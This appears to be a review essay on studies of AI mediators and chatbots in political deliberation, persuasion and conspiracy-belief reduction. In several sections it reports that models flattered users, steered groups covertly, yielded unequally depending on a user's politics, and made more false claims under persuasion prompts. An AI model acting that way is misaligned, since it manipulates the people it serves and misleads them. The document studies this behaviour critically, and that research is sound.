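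In a further 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not increase. This supports the case for mediation because both kinds of group had access to opposing views, but only those that received them through a mediated statement converged. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged to a similar degree, which suggests that a good summary of common ground has this effect whether a person or an AI writes it.

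We can't tell from convergence whether members found the better argument or merely the more popular one. The initial majority grew in roughly 30% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The machine also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of the assembly's nine questions, separate groups tended to move in the same direction, which could reflect good arguments or steering by the summaries. Support for imprisoning fewer people, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The assembly heard no expert testimony, so participants could learn only from each other.

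To see how the statements treated minorities, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. They then estimated the minority's weight, *w*, from this equation:

statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 100, the revision moved the statement from 71 to 64. The critiques therefore gave minorities more influence than their share of the group, even though people's opinions were more likely to shift towards the majority.

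This measure covers positions but not reasons, so a statement could sit at exactly the right point on the line and still leave out the minority's best argument. In the comparison with human mediators, outside raters found that the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the human ones, but they saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

### What the developers claim now

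Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the machine's developers, define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily believing them deeply. This makes their claim more limited than "AI produces consensus". A useful statement might include one point on which the group agrees and another on which it disagrees. They write that an AI mediator should support discussion and not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". In surveys after the original experiments, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

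They see the main promise in scale. A human mediator can summarise five opinions but not a thousand, whereas a model may be able to read them all. But a model that aims only for endorsement might write a short, bland statement that nobody could object to. To avoid this, they propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among groups of tables. Participants could check the statement at each level. Nobody has yet shown that this works.

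The reward model may also predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would distort the simulated election. Some participants might exaggerate their views to pull the statement towards their position. The experiments had no political stakes, and people may behave differently when the result could become a law.

The machine's developers trained it on thousands of participants' rankings and ratings, and found that their small model outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so a current model with a good prompt might close the gap. *Beyond Moderation* tests a related system in which people do talk to each other. Between rounds of discussion, an AI facilitator proposes consensus statements for a vote and suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations and found them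 more nuanced, and the effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views.

### Tone, evidence and willingness to compromise

Neither the rewording assistant nor the Habermas Machine shows which part of a respectful message makes it effective. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, separated the parts in an experiment with 3,303 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote a post about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, which the researchers presented as a reply from another social media user, so the message came from an opponent rather than a mediator.

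The researchers built each reply from four short passages. They generated each passage with a separate prompt so that, for example, a rude opening would not weaken the evidence that followed. The first passage was either respectful or sarcastic. The second identified the writer as a supporter of the participant's own party, of the opposing party, or of neither. The third gave evidence against the participant's position or only expressed an emotion such as anger or sadness. In the last, the writer either welcomed further discussion or said that compromise was unlikely.

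Three people coded the answers participants wrote. A high-quality answer gave a clear reason for its position or showed willingness to compromise, without disrespect or a partisan attack. A respectful tone in the reply participants received increased the share of high-quality answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six and willingness to compromise by five. Replies that had all three and mentioned no party received high-quality answers an estimated 47% of the time, compared with 24% for replies with the opposite features. Among the roughly 300 people who received exactly these combinations, the figures were 47% and 29%.

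Part of this improvement follows from how quality is defined, since polite answers count towards it and people tend to return politeness. But the effects went beyond people returning the behaviour they were shown. Evidence made answers less disrespectful, and an offer to compromise made people more likely to give some reason for their view. Evidence and respect also made participants more willing to accept that their opponents had valid reasons and knew what they were talking about. The offer to compromise had no significant effect on this.

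The experiment comes closer than the others to showing that manner affects how people judge arguments. Participants thought a sarcastic writer made worse arguments and knew less about politics, whether or not the reply contained evidence. If a mediator could remove the sarcasm, people might judge the argument more fairly. However, participants also thought a writer made better arguments when the writer offered to compromise, although the offer added nothing to the case. A mediator that makes every argument sound friendlier may therefore raise the ratings of weak arguments as well as strong ones.

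In an exploratory analysis, evidence improved participants' answers to sarcastic and respectful replies by similar amounts. This also counts against the idea that people stop listening once someone insults them, since evidence should then have improved answers to sarcastic replies less. Insults did harm the conversation, but participants could apparently still respond to the evidence that came with them.

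None of the changes affected participants' positions or how certain they were. Even a reply with evidence moved them no more than one that expressed an emotion and gave no argument. Participants had chosen issues they cared about and read only one reply, so large shifts were unlikely. They may have considered the evidence and found it unconvincing, or never seriously considered it. The researchers measured how good participants thought the writer's arguments were, but not whether they could tell a strong argument from a weak one.

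### When agreement and civility are the wrong aim

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and its developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five members believe that crime has doubled when it has actually fallen, a statement that repeats the mistake may beat one that corrects it, because the simulated election is decided by predicted approval.

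In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the Habermas Machine avoids the friction through which people learn what their opponents value, and that a statement everyone can sign may therefore create an illusion of consensus. The 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, which raises some doubt about whether the machine follows the philosopher it is named after.

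Some disagreements are about values, and more information won't settle them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that such conflicts should stay visible, and that people should be able to tell whether an AI system has changed its answer for a good reason or only to please them. If Dana thinks murderers deserve death and Luis thinks the state should never kill, a mediator that gets them both to endorse "a fair and effective justice system" has hidden their dispute.

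Softer wording can also hide a judgement that someone needs to hear. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examines whether receptive wording makes it easier for people to engage with comments telling them they were in the wrong, or turns that criticism into unwarranted validation. The title reflects the hope that a writer can be receptive without giving way. A mediator would have to do the same whenever one side of a debate has a much weaker argument.

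Other critics doubt that reducing polarisation is a good goal. *A Review and Provocation*, from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, summarises an article by Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, who argue that inequality threatens democracy more than polarisation does. They point out that measures of polarisation ignore what each side stands for, and so treat white supremacists and racial justice activists as equivalent poles. A movement for equal rights may polarise a country because it challenges an injustice that people had been too polite to discuss. If a mediator then draws everyone towards the middle, it helps preserve the injustice.

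Argyle and colleagues anticipated this criticism, and they cite Kreiss and McGregor's article among the reasons for their choice of goal. They defined a good conversation as one in which people feel understood and respected, and did not try to bring opinions closer together. They stress that reciprocity does not mean condoning an opponent's ideas. Their results support this defence. The assistant did not change people's views on gun policy, so an activist could use it and remain just as committed to the cause.

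The defence is less convincing for the Habermas Machine, which its developers trained to win endorsement and evaluated partly by whether groups converged. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. They also want the machine to be part of a larger process that could include expert testimony or an AI assistant that helps participants check claims. Either could make participants' opinions better informed before the machine summarises them, but the published experiments included neither.

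In King's College London's *The key to better online debate?* (2025), Rasmussen defends civility without claiming that it changes minds, calling reasoned, respectful and open discussion "a valuable democratic outcome in itself". That view is reasonable, and it would justify a mediator that helps people live with their disagreements even if they weigh arguments no better than before.

Respect also has limits in the theory that Argyle and colleagues rely on, under which citizens should respect opponents who make a good-faith effort to justify their views. Their assistant offered to soften every message it intercepted, whether or not the partner was arguing in good faith, and let the sender decide.

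## The case that arguments matter more than conversational style

Other researchers think people change their minds mainly when they learn something new and relevant. On this view, a mediator's conversational strategy matters less than the information people receive. A polite rewording of Luis's message may please Dana, but it won't tell her that murder rates can fall for reasons unrelated to executions. If someone does tell her, she may take it as seriously from a blunt speaker as from a gentle one.

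This view predicts that a chatbot would change far fewer minds without its evidence, even if it kept its conversational style, and that losing the style alone would make little difference. Most of the relevant experiments used persuaders rather than mediators, so they show what changes people's opinions, but not whether those people also judge the arguments better.

### A chatbot, a person and a page of text

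Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, came closest to testing a mediator, using chatbots that tried to move people on both sides of an issue towards the middle. Both experiments followed preregistered analysis plans.

In the first experiment, 811 US adults placed themselves on a seven-point scale of support for Ukraine, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it took for Ukraine to win (7). Walter treated 4, keeping support at its current level, as the unpolarised answer, and excluded people who had already chosen it. The others could chat with GPT-4o for six minutes. For about half of them, Walter put a fact-checked list of arguments in the system prompt and instructed the model to make clear that it thought the moderate position was best. The control group talked to a bot that Walter calls neutral, although its instructions were to validate people's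 opinions and avoid changing them.

After the chat, 32.8% of the people who talked to the depolarising bot were closer to the midpoint, compared with 9.1% of the control group. On average, the bot reduced the distance from the midpoint by 0.39 scale points relative to the control. Walter describes this as about 20 percentage points, which appears to mean a fifth of the starting distance. The effect was still significant about a month later, when 70% of the participants answered the same question in a survey Walter had disguised as an unrelated study. But because the control bot was meant to keep people's views where they were, the experiment may overstate the depolarising bot's effect relative to a neutral one.

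Both prompts asked for the same simple, friendly style and told the model that participants "must like you after this interaction". But people enjoyed the depolarising bot less, trusted it less and felt it addressed their concerns less well. They also reported getting more new information from it. It changed more minds despite being liked less, as the information view would predict, but it was also the only bot prompted to change them.

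In the second experiment, 838 people considered whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. Walter prepared ten arguments, five for each side. One group discussed the question with GPT-4o, which had the arguments in its prompt. People in another group each talked to someone from the opposing side, who could also see the arguments and would earn $1 for moving their partner towards the middle. A third group just read the arguments.

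| How people met the arguments | Average change in distance from the midpoint | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Static text | −0.24 | −0.36 to −0.12 |
| AI chatbot | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.03 |
| Human persuader | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.03 |

Walter found no significant difference between the three and concluded that they worked about equally well. The abstract says all three reduced polarisation, but the change among people who talked to a human could easily be due to chance.

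If a list works as well as a chatbot that has the same list, then listening, acknowledging and answering objections can't add much, because a page of text does none of these things. People did enjoy the chatbot most and found it best at addressing their individual concerns, but this brought them no closer to the middle than the text did. In Walter's analysis, people moved further if they trusted the source and felt they had learned something, whereas enjoyment made no clear difference. (Another regression in the paper has learning pointing the other way, perhaps because the survey asked how much of the information people already knew.)

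However, failing to find a difference between the text and the chatbot does not show that they were equally effective. Walter's standard errors imply that the text beat the chatbot by 0.10 points, give or take 0.17. The text may therefore have been much better, or the chatbot may have been better by up to 0.07 points, which is half its measured effect. Conversation may also have made each argument more effective but left room for fewer, so that the two effects cancelled out. Readers saw all ten arguments, while a typical chat with the AI included only four.

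The experiment also lacked a control group that received no arguments, so some of the movement may be the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle. The human persuaders moved 0.12 points towards the midpoint, slightly more than the people they were trying to persuade. They had seen the list too, so the arguments may have influenced them, but drift could equally explain their movement.

### Removing the facts from a chatbot

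A more direct test of the information view is to remove the information, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did in *Just the Facts*. They used a chatbot that they had earlier found could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons. A model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time. The final analysis included 1,290 people.

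| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 10.9 |
| Instructions to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Instructions to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the chatbot will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Instructions to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Both predictions held. Only the last version clearly differed from the original in how well it worked. A model that rated the messages scored it as building as much rapport as the original. It still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories and feelings, for example by asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. The original was more likely to offer a specific fact, such as the horizontal rod that held out the flag on the Moon. The version that only informed people showed much less warmth than the original and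 worked just as well.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of style. It could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, which is more than half of the original effect, so it could have missed a moderate contribution from warmth. None of the versions was rude, and the debate condition changed only how the researchers described the conversation to participants. The no-evidence prompt removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so we can't tell which mattered most. The result also may not carry over to disputes about values, because conspiracy theories are mainly claims about what happened.

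In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's own reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. After adjustment for the control group and starting beliefs, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. Like Walter's result, this suggests that most of the benefit does not require a conversation.

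A chatbot can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories when it has few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested one within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the Trump experiment, talking to the chatbot reduced belief by 5.6 points more than reading a list of the known facts did. In the Kirk experiment, the difference was 6.5 points.

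Almost nothing was publicly known about the Trump gunman's motives. Compared with its conversations about older conspiracy theories, the chatbot used less factual argument, asked more questions and put more emphasis on what was still unknown. A mediator might use these techniques, so the result is evidence against the idea that facts alone explain the chatbot's effect. It is weaker evidence against the idea that arguments alone explain it, because one of the chatbot's points was that missing information is not evidence of a cover-up, which is a good argument even though it contains no new facts. The list was also the same for everyone, whereas the chatbot could respond to each person's theory.

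### Eight strategies and the number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of prompted strategies, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Each model tried to persuade the participant of a particular position, using one of eight randomly assigned prompts.

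The simplest prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved people 8.3 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The best prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two prompts did worse than the simple one: moral reframing, which adapts an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which involves listening without judgement and inviting people to talk about their own experiences. Deep canvassing is probably the closest of the eight strategies to respectful mediation, so its poor result is evidence against the idea that listening makes people easier to persuade, at least in text chats that typically last nine minutes.

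The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of movement. Across all the experiments' conditions, which also varied the models and their training, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among models already trained for general use by their developers.

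"Explained" here means statistically associated with, not necessarily caused by, because the researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model reason more clearly or sound more confident. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between information density and persuasion averaged 0.76, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Even if the 44% figure is taken at face value, other factors account for more than half of the variation.

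Walter found the opposite pattern within individual AI chats, where people moved less towards the middle when the chatbot used more arguments. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information. Alternatively, resistant people may have kept objecting, which led the chatbot to give more arguments.

The two studies' results on conversation also differ. Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But a message of that length has room for only a few claims, while Walter's readers saw ten arguments, most of them with figures or a cited source. Conversation may be more persuasive than text mainly when it delivers more information.

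*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested this by comparing AI models with elite debaters who had practised against the AI. Without restrictions, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved people 4.1 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters.

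The restriction also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, so it changed more than information. But those ratings fell by 6 to 7 points, while ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

### Stories after seven weeks

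The effect of information on people's opinions can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effects of another kind of argument lasted longer, the choice of strategy would matter more than the immediate effects suggest.

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) looked for such a difference. A GPT-3.5 chatbot tried to persuade Americans that buying and selling kidneys should be legal. It used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (legal sales would save lives), deontological (people have a right to decide about their own bodies), emotional or narrative. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Of the 632 people who began the study, 449 answered again after seven weeks.

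All four kinds of argument raised support by similar amounts at first. The average rise on a nine-point scale was 0.55 points after the utilitarian and deontological arguments and 0.58 after the emotional and narrative ones. At seven weeks, only the people who had heard narrative arguments still differed significantly from their starting point.

That is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer. The narrative effect barely reached significance (*p* = 0.045), and the utilitarian effect just missed it (*p* = 0.08), but they were nearly the same size, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. A direct test showed no detectable difference in how much the groups had changed (*p* = 0.77), and the four chatbot groups together no longer differed clearly from the control group. Even if none of the four effects had lasted, there would be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one passing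 the usual threshold. By eighteen weeks, the narrative effect was no longer significant either.

The thesis's sample replies suggest that the four bots performed so similarly because they made much the same argument in different styles. When a user objects that the poor would be exploited and black markets would arise, the utilitarian, deontological and emotional bots all answer that a regulated market would reduce these problems. The narrative bot makes much the same argument through a story about Leila, a woman with kidney failure whose village bans kidney sales, which leads to a dangerous black market.

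Sheen's second experiment is harder to reconcile with the information view. A week after a chat about kidney sales or free trade, people who could accurately recall one of the chatbot's arguments had changed their minds no more than people who could not. Those who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds slightly more. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, and so be unable to reconsider it if one of those reasons turned out to be wrong.

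### When the information is false

People normally judge a question better after learning relevant facts, so it may be reassuring that chatbots persuade with information rather than charm, provided the information is true. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

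The information prompt, which persuaded best, also made some models less accurate. Under that prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. A conversation would therefore have contained roughly 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones, compared with at most about 8 and 2 under other prompts.

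The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model told to produce a lot of evidence may run short of good evidence and start using bad evidence. If so, a developer could remove the false claims from a mediator's replies without making them much less persuasive.

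Users are unlikely to do this checking themselves. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. This weakens any argument that relies on what people say they learned, including Walter's. The models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so the problem depends partly on which model a developer chooses.

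Accurate information can still mislead if it is selective. Walter fact-checked all the arguments about Ukraine but gave the chatbot a different list for each side. For people who wanted less support, one argument began "We don't pay all that much" and put US aid at about 0.35% of a year's economic output. For people who wanted more support, another began "We pay a lot" and gave a total of $175 billion. Someone who heard both would understand the cost better than someone who heard only the one that pushed them towards the middle. In an earlier draft, Walter said it was a "debatable design choice" to treat the current level of support as the unpolarised opinion, because the question is partly about values.

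The political experiments of 2025 have a similar limitation. The models persuaded people towards positions on both the left and the right, and those changes can't all have been improvements. The conspiracy experiments are better evidence of improved judgement, because most of the theories people named are false and believing them less usually brings someone closer to the truth.

But a person can come to hold a more accurate belief without getting better at judging claims. They may give up one false theory because a chatbot rebutted it, and be just as likely to believe the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) distinguishes relying on a chatbot's corrections from learning to recognise false claims without help, and its title gives the result.

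## The case that mediators push opinions even when meant to be neutral

Most of the chatbots in those persuasion experiments were told to move people in a chosen direction, but other researchers worry about mediators that have no such instructions. A mediator has to decide which points to repeat, what to leave out of a summary and which question to ask next, and each choice can affect where a discussion ends. Even polite questions that don't openly take a side can have this effect. If the mediator asks Dana and Luis whether they could accept executions for only the very worst murders, they will probably start bargaining over which murders count. If it asks instead whether life imprisonment would protect people just as well, they will talk about abolition.

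On this view, a mediator instructed to be neutral may avoid arguing for a position but could still influence people's conclusions. The mediator might sound fair in a transcript and still have steered people, so researchers need to compare what people conclude with and without it.

### Dividing money between charities

Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison with real money in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They had 879 people, in groups of three, help decide how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the donations, so members had a reason to agree whatever the split.

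The first study, with 204 people, compared three models. Each group had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini in different rounds, all with the same short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two prompted strategies against having no facilitator. One prompt told the model to summarise people's views and gently guide them towards a split. The other, called "principles-based", listed six ways a discussion can go wrong, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons, and suggested a response to each. Both prompts described the model as "a neutral facilitator" and told it not to introduce ideas.

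The main outcome was a consensus score based on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for how closely people's ratings agree:

α = 1 − (average squared gap between members on the same charity) / (average squared gap between any two of the group's nine figures)

The researchers converted α to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula (300α + 100) / 4, counting anything below zero as zero. Suppose three members divide the budget 60/20/20, 50/30/20 and 40/40/20. The average squared gap between two allocations is 133 for the same charity and 450 among all nine allocations, so α is 0.70 and the group scores 78. Three people score 100 whether they all choose 50/50/0 or all choose 40/30/30, so the score can't show whether a facilitator has steered a group towards a particular split.

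| Second study | Consensus before | Consensus after | Gain | Messages from members | Variance in messages per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 | 15.0 | 2.22 |
| Summarising | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 14.0 | 2.39 |
| Principles-based | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 | 14.0 | 2.14 |

Neither strategy improved consensus significantly more than discussion alone, but participants preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, yet members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as without one. Their satisfaction ratings straight after each round were also the same with and without a facilitator, at 4.5 out of 5. In the first study, people liked Haiku least, although it left them the most room to talk. They preferred GPT-5 mini, which wrote nearly six times as many words as the three members combined.

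The facilitators changed where the money went. On average, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. In the first study, Gemini appeared to increase the share for an animal welfare charity, but every round in that study had a facilitator, so the baseline had to come from other groups.

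### How a repeated proposal becomes an anchor

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the facilitators steered groups by repeating members' proposals. Repetition can make an unusual proposal seem more legitimate or turn it into an anchor, a number that pulls people's later choices towards it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have $100 to divide. Ana and Ben each want to give $30 to a women's charity, and Carl wants to give it nothing. If they talk without a mediator and weigh each person's view equally, they settle on the average, $20. Now suppose a mediator tells them that their proposals range from $0 to $30 and that they might look for a midpoint, so they agree on $15. The mediator has summarised the proposals accurately and suggested no amount of its own, but it has given Carl's view as much weight as Ana's and Ben's combined. The charity gets $5 less, or 5 percentage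 points of the budget, although the group reaches full agreement either way. The summarising prompt in the experiment encouraged this kind of reply, since one of its examples offers to "test whether there's a midpoint or blended approach".

In one discussion from the first study, a member wanted to split the money 40/40/20 between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but was happy to change. Gemini restated both proposals, and nine seconds later the first member offered to move to 50/50/0. Gemini then proposed that split and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, but nobody did. Calling the alternative symbolic made it sound like a token gesture, though all three members preferred animals and might have reached the same result without Gemini.

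Anchoring doesn't fully explain why one charity lost money on average across many groups, because some unusual proposals are high instead of low. If Carl had wanted to give the women's charity $90, the midpoint would have been $60 and the average $50, so the charity would have gained $10 from the same summary. For it to lose overall, either most of the unusual proposals were low or the facilitator repeated the low ones more often. An experiment could test the anchoring explanation directly by randomly choosing which member's proposal the facilitator restates.

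### How strong the evidence of steering is

The researchers designed the experiment to measure consensus and describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two strategies, there were 18 comparisons, so at least one could easily have passed the usual significance threshold by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, because its *p*-value was below 0.001 and would stay below 0.02 after multiplying by 18 to allow for the number of comparisons.

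That *p*-value may be too low, however, if the test treated members of the same group as independent, since they had influenced one another. The analysis also compared final allocations rather than how much people changed their minds during the discussion, so some of the gap could come from groups that happened to like the charity less from the start. Parisi and colleagues found larger shifts for charities on which people's allocations varied more. That would fit anchoring, but chance differences are also larger for those charities.

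The finding that facilitators did not improve consensus is hard to generalise too. At least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement, which left little room for improvement. Members had the same information, few conflicting interests and only five minutes to talk. Dana and Luis, who disagree about evidence and insult each other, might gain more from a facilitator.

The experiment also didn't include human facilitators, so we don't know whether a person would have steered the groups less. There was no correct split either, so we can't tell from the allocations alone whether a misleading summary or a more thoughtful discussion led groups to give one charity 5.5 points less.

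### Influence when there is a right answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, studied a task where influence is easier to evaluate. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Some facts about the candidates were available to everyone, and others to only one member. Each member's information alone pointed to the wrong candidate, so a group could identify the right one only by pooling what its members knew.

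In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when members seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33%). They did so in 26 of the 46 groups (57%) in each of the other two conditions, where the model either messaged each member privately or addressed the whole group.

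This mediator influenced decisions without knowing the right answer, and mostly improved them. Part of the improvement may come from greater agreement, because groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group with two correct members and one dissenter counted as wrong. But groups that the model addressed together also shared more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7, which suggests that they used the evidence better. An improvement would be harder to show in a dispute about the death penalty, where researchers have no agreed answer to check against.

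### Opinions that move without an instruction to persuade

A mediator may also steer people because the model behind it argues better for one side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (had not gone far enough) to 10 (had gone too far). Most then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

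One version of the model had no assigned position on feminism. Its prompt contained only an introduction to the topic and instructions to keep its replies short and the conversation going. Compared with the control group, people who talked to it moved 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. People moved 0.96 points towards that view when the model was prompted to support it, and 0.38 points the other way when the model was prompted to argue that feminism had gone too far. The version with no assigned position therefore changed opinions about as much as the version prompted to argue that feminism had gone too far.

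This shows that a model can shift opinions without being told to persuade, but it doesn't show that a neutral instruction would fail, because the prompt never asked for neutrality or for both sides of the argument. The study also involved only one model, since retired, and one topic. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for one side may be easier to find, and that people may feel social pressure to give the more feminist answer. They did not check whether the change lasted.

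The transcripts suggest another problem for a mediator that has to present both sides. When GPT-4o supported "not far enough", it addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed. When it supported "too far", it did so for only 25%, and it hedged and changed the subject more often. If a mediator had the same difficulty, Luis might hear a vague version of Dana's case while Dana heard a detailed version of his, even though the mediator was instructed to treat both sides equally.

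People may not notice this kind of imbalance, since they found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took. The researchers used another model to code the transcripts, and it classified GPT-4o as sycophantic in 98% of the conversations where it had no assigned position, meaning that it relied on praise and softened criticism to avoid challenging people. Sycophancy was associated with warmer feelings about the conversation but not with opinion change, though the researchers had few conversations without it for comparison.

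### Conceding more to one side

A mediator using the accommodating style has to choose whose points to concede. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models yield more readily to some people than to others, counting a model as yielding when it accepts a user's argument or strengthens it.

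Researchers first replayed 5,376 debates from Debate.org, a site where people argued over several rounds and readers voted on the winner. By the end, the models yielded to 39% of left-wing users, 15.5% of right-wing users and 3.3% of users on the radical right. But the groups had argued for different positions, so the models might have agreed more with left-wing conclusions.

The researchers had language models play users of each political type arguing both sides of the same 62 propositions, so that they could separate the effect of a user's politics from that of the position. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it would burden workers, and a right-wing user because it would give the state too much power. For the same position, the models being tested were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to yield to left-wing users than to right-wing ones. The gap remained when two opponents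 took part in the same conversation, so it wasn't only a habit of agreeing with whoever was speaking. The models also yielded more often to users who sounded like experts (51%) than to those who seemed to know little (41%). Whether users relied on emotion, facts or questions mattered less.

Some of this unequal yielding may be reasonable. Experts often give better reasons, and the left-wing and right-wing arguments for the same position may have differed in quality despite the researchers' checks. The study tested only Qwen and Llama models and did not instruct any of them to mediate. But it gives developers a good reason to test whether a model yields unequally before they use it to mediate between opponents.

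If the Debate.org rates applied to a mediator, and Dana and Luis each made ten points typical of their side, the mediator would concede about four of Luis's points and one or two of Dana's. Readers who support the death penalty would often be told that the other side had a point, while readers who oppose it rarely would. Suppose this moves Dana from 9 to 7 on the scale from 0 to 10 and leaves Luis at 1. Their average distance from the middle falls from 4 to 3, which an experiment would report as depolarisation, but their average position also moves towards Luis's side, from 5 to 4. A mediator that yields more readily to expertise would have a similar effect on people of any politics, since it might give a layperson with a good point less credit than a fluent specialist with a weak one.

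A mediator could also favour whoever argues more. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI assistants with simulated users on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Assistants took the user's side at a median rate of 50% when users asked for their opinion and 79% when users argued their case without asking. Two equally persistent opponents might cancel each other out, but if Dana posts ten messages and Luis posts two, the mediator may end up closer to Dana's view.

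AI mediators can also misrepresent large groups. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 300 opinions on each topic and consistently represented unusual opinions less well than the rest. The gap was about 34 times the gap for randomly chosen opinions. That ratio shows that the bias is systematic, but the bias could still be small because the gap for random opinions was almost zero. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports AI facilitation but acknowledges that summaries under-represent minorities and can depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions.

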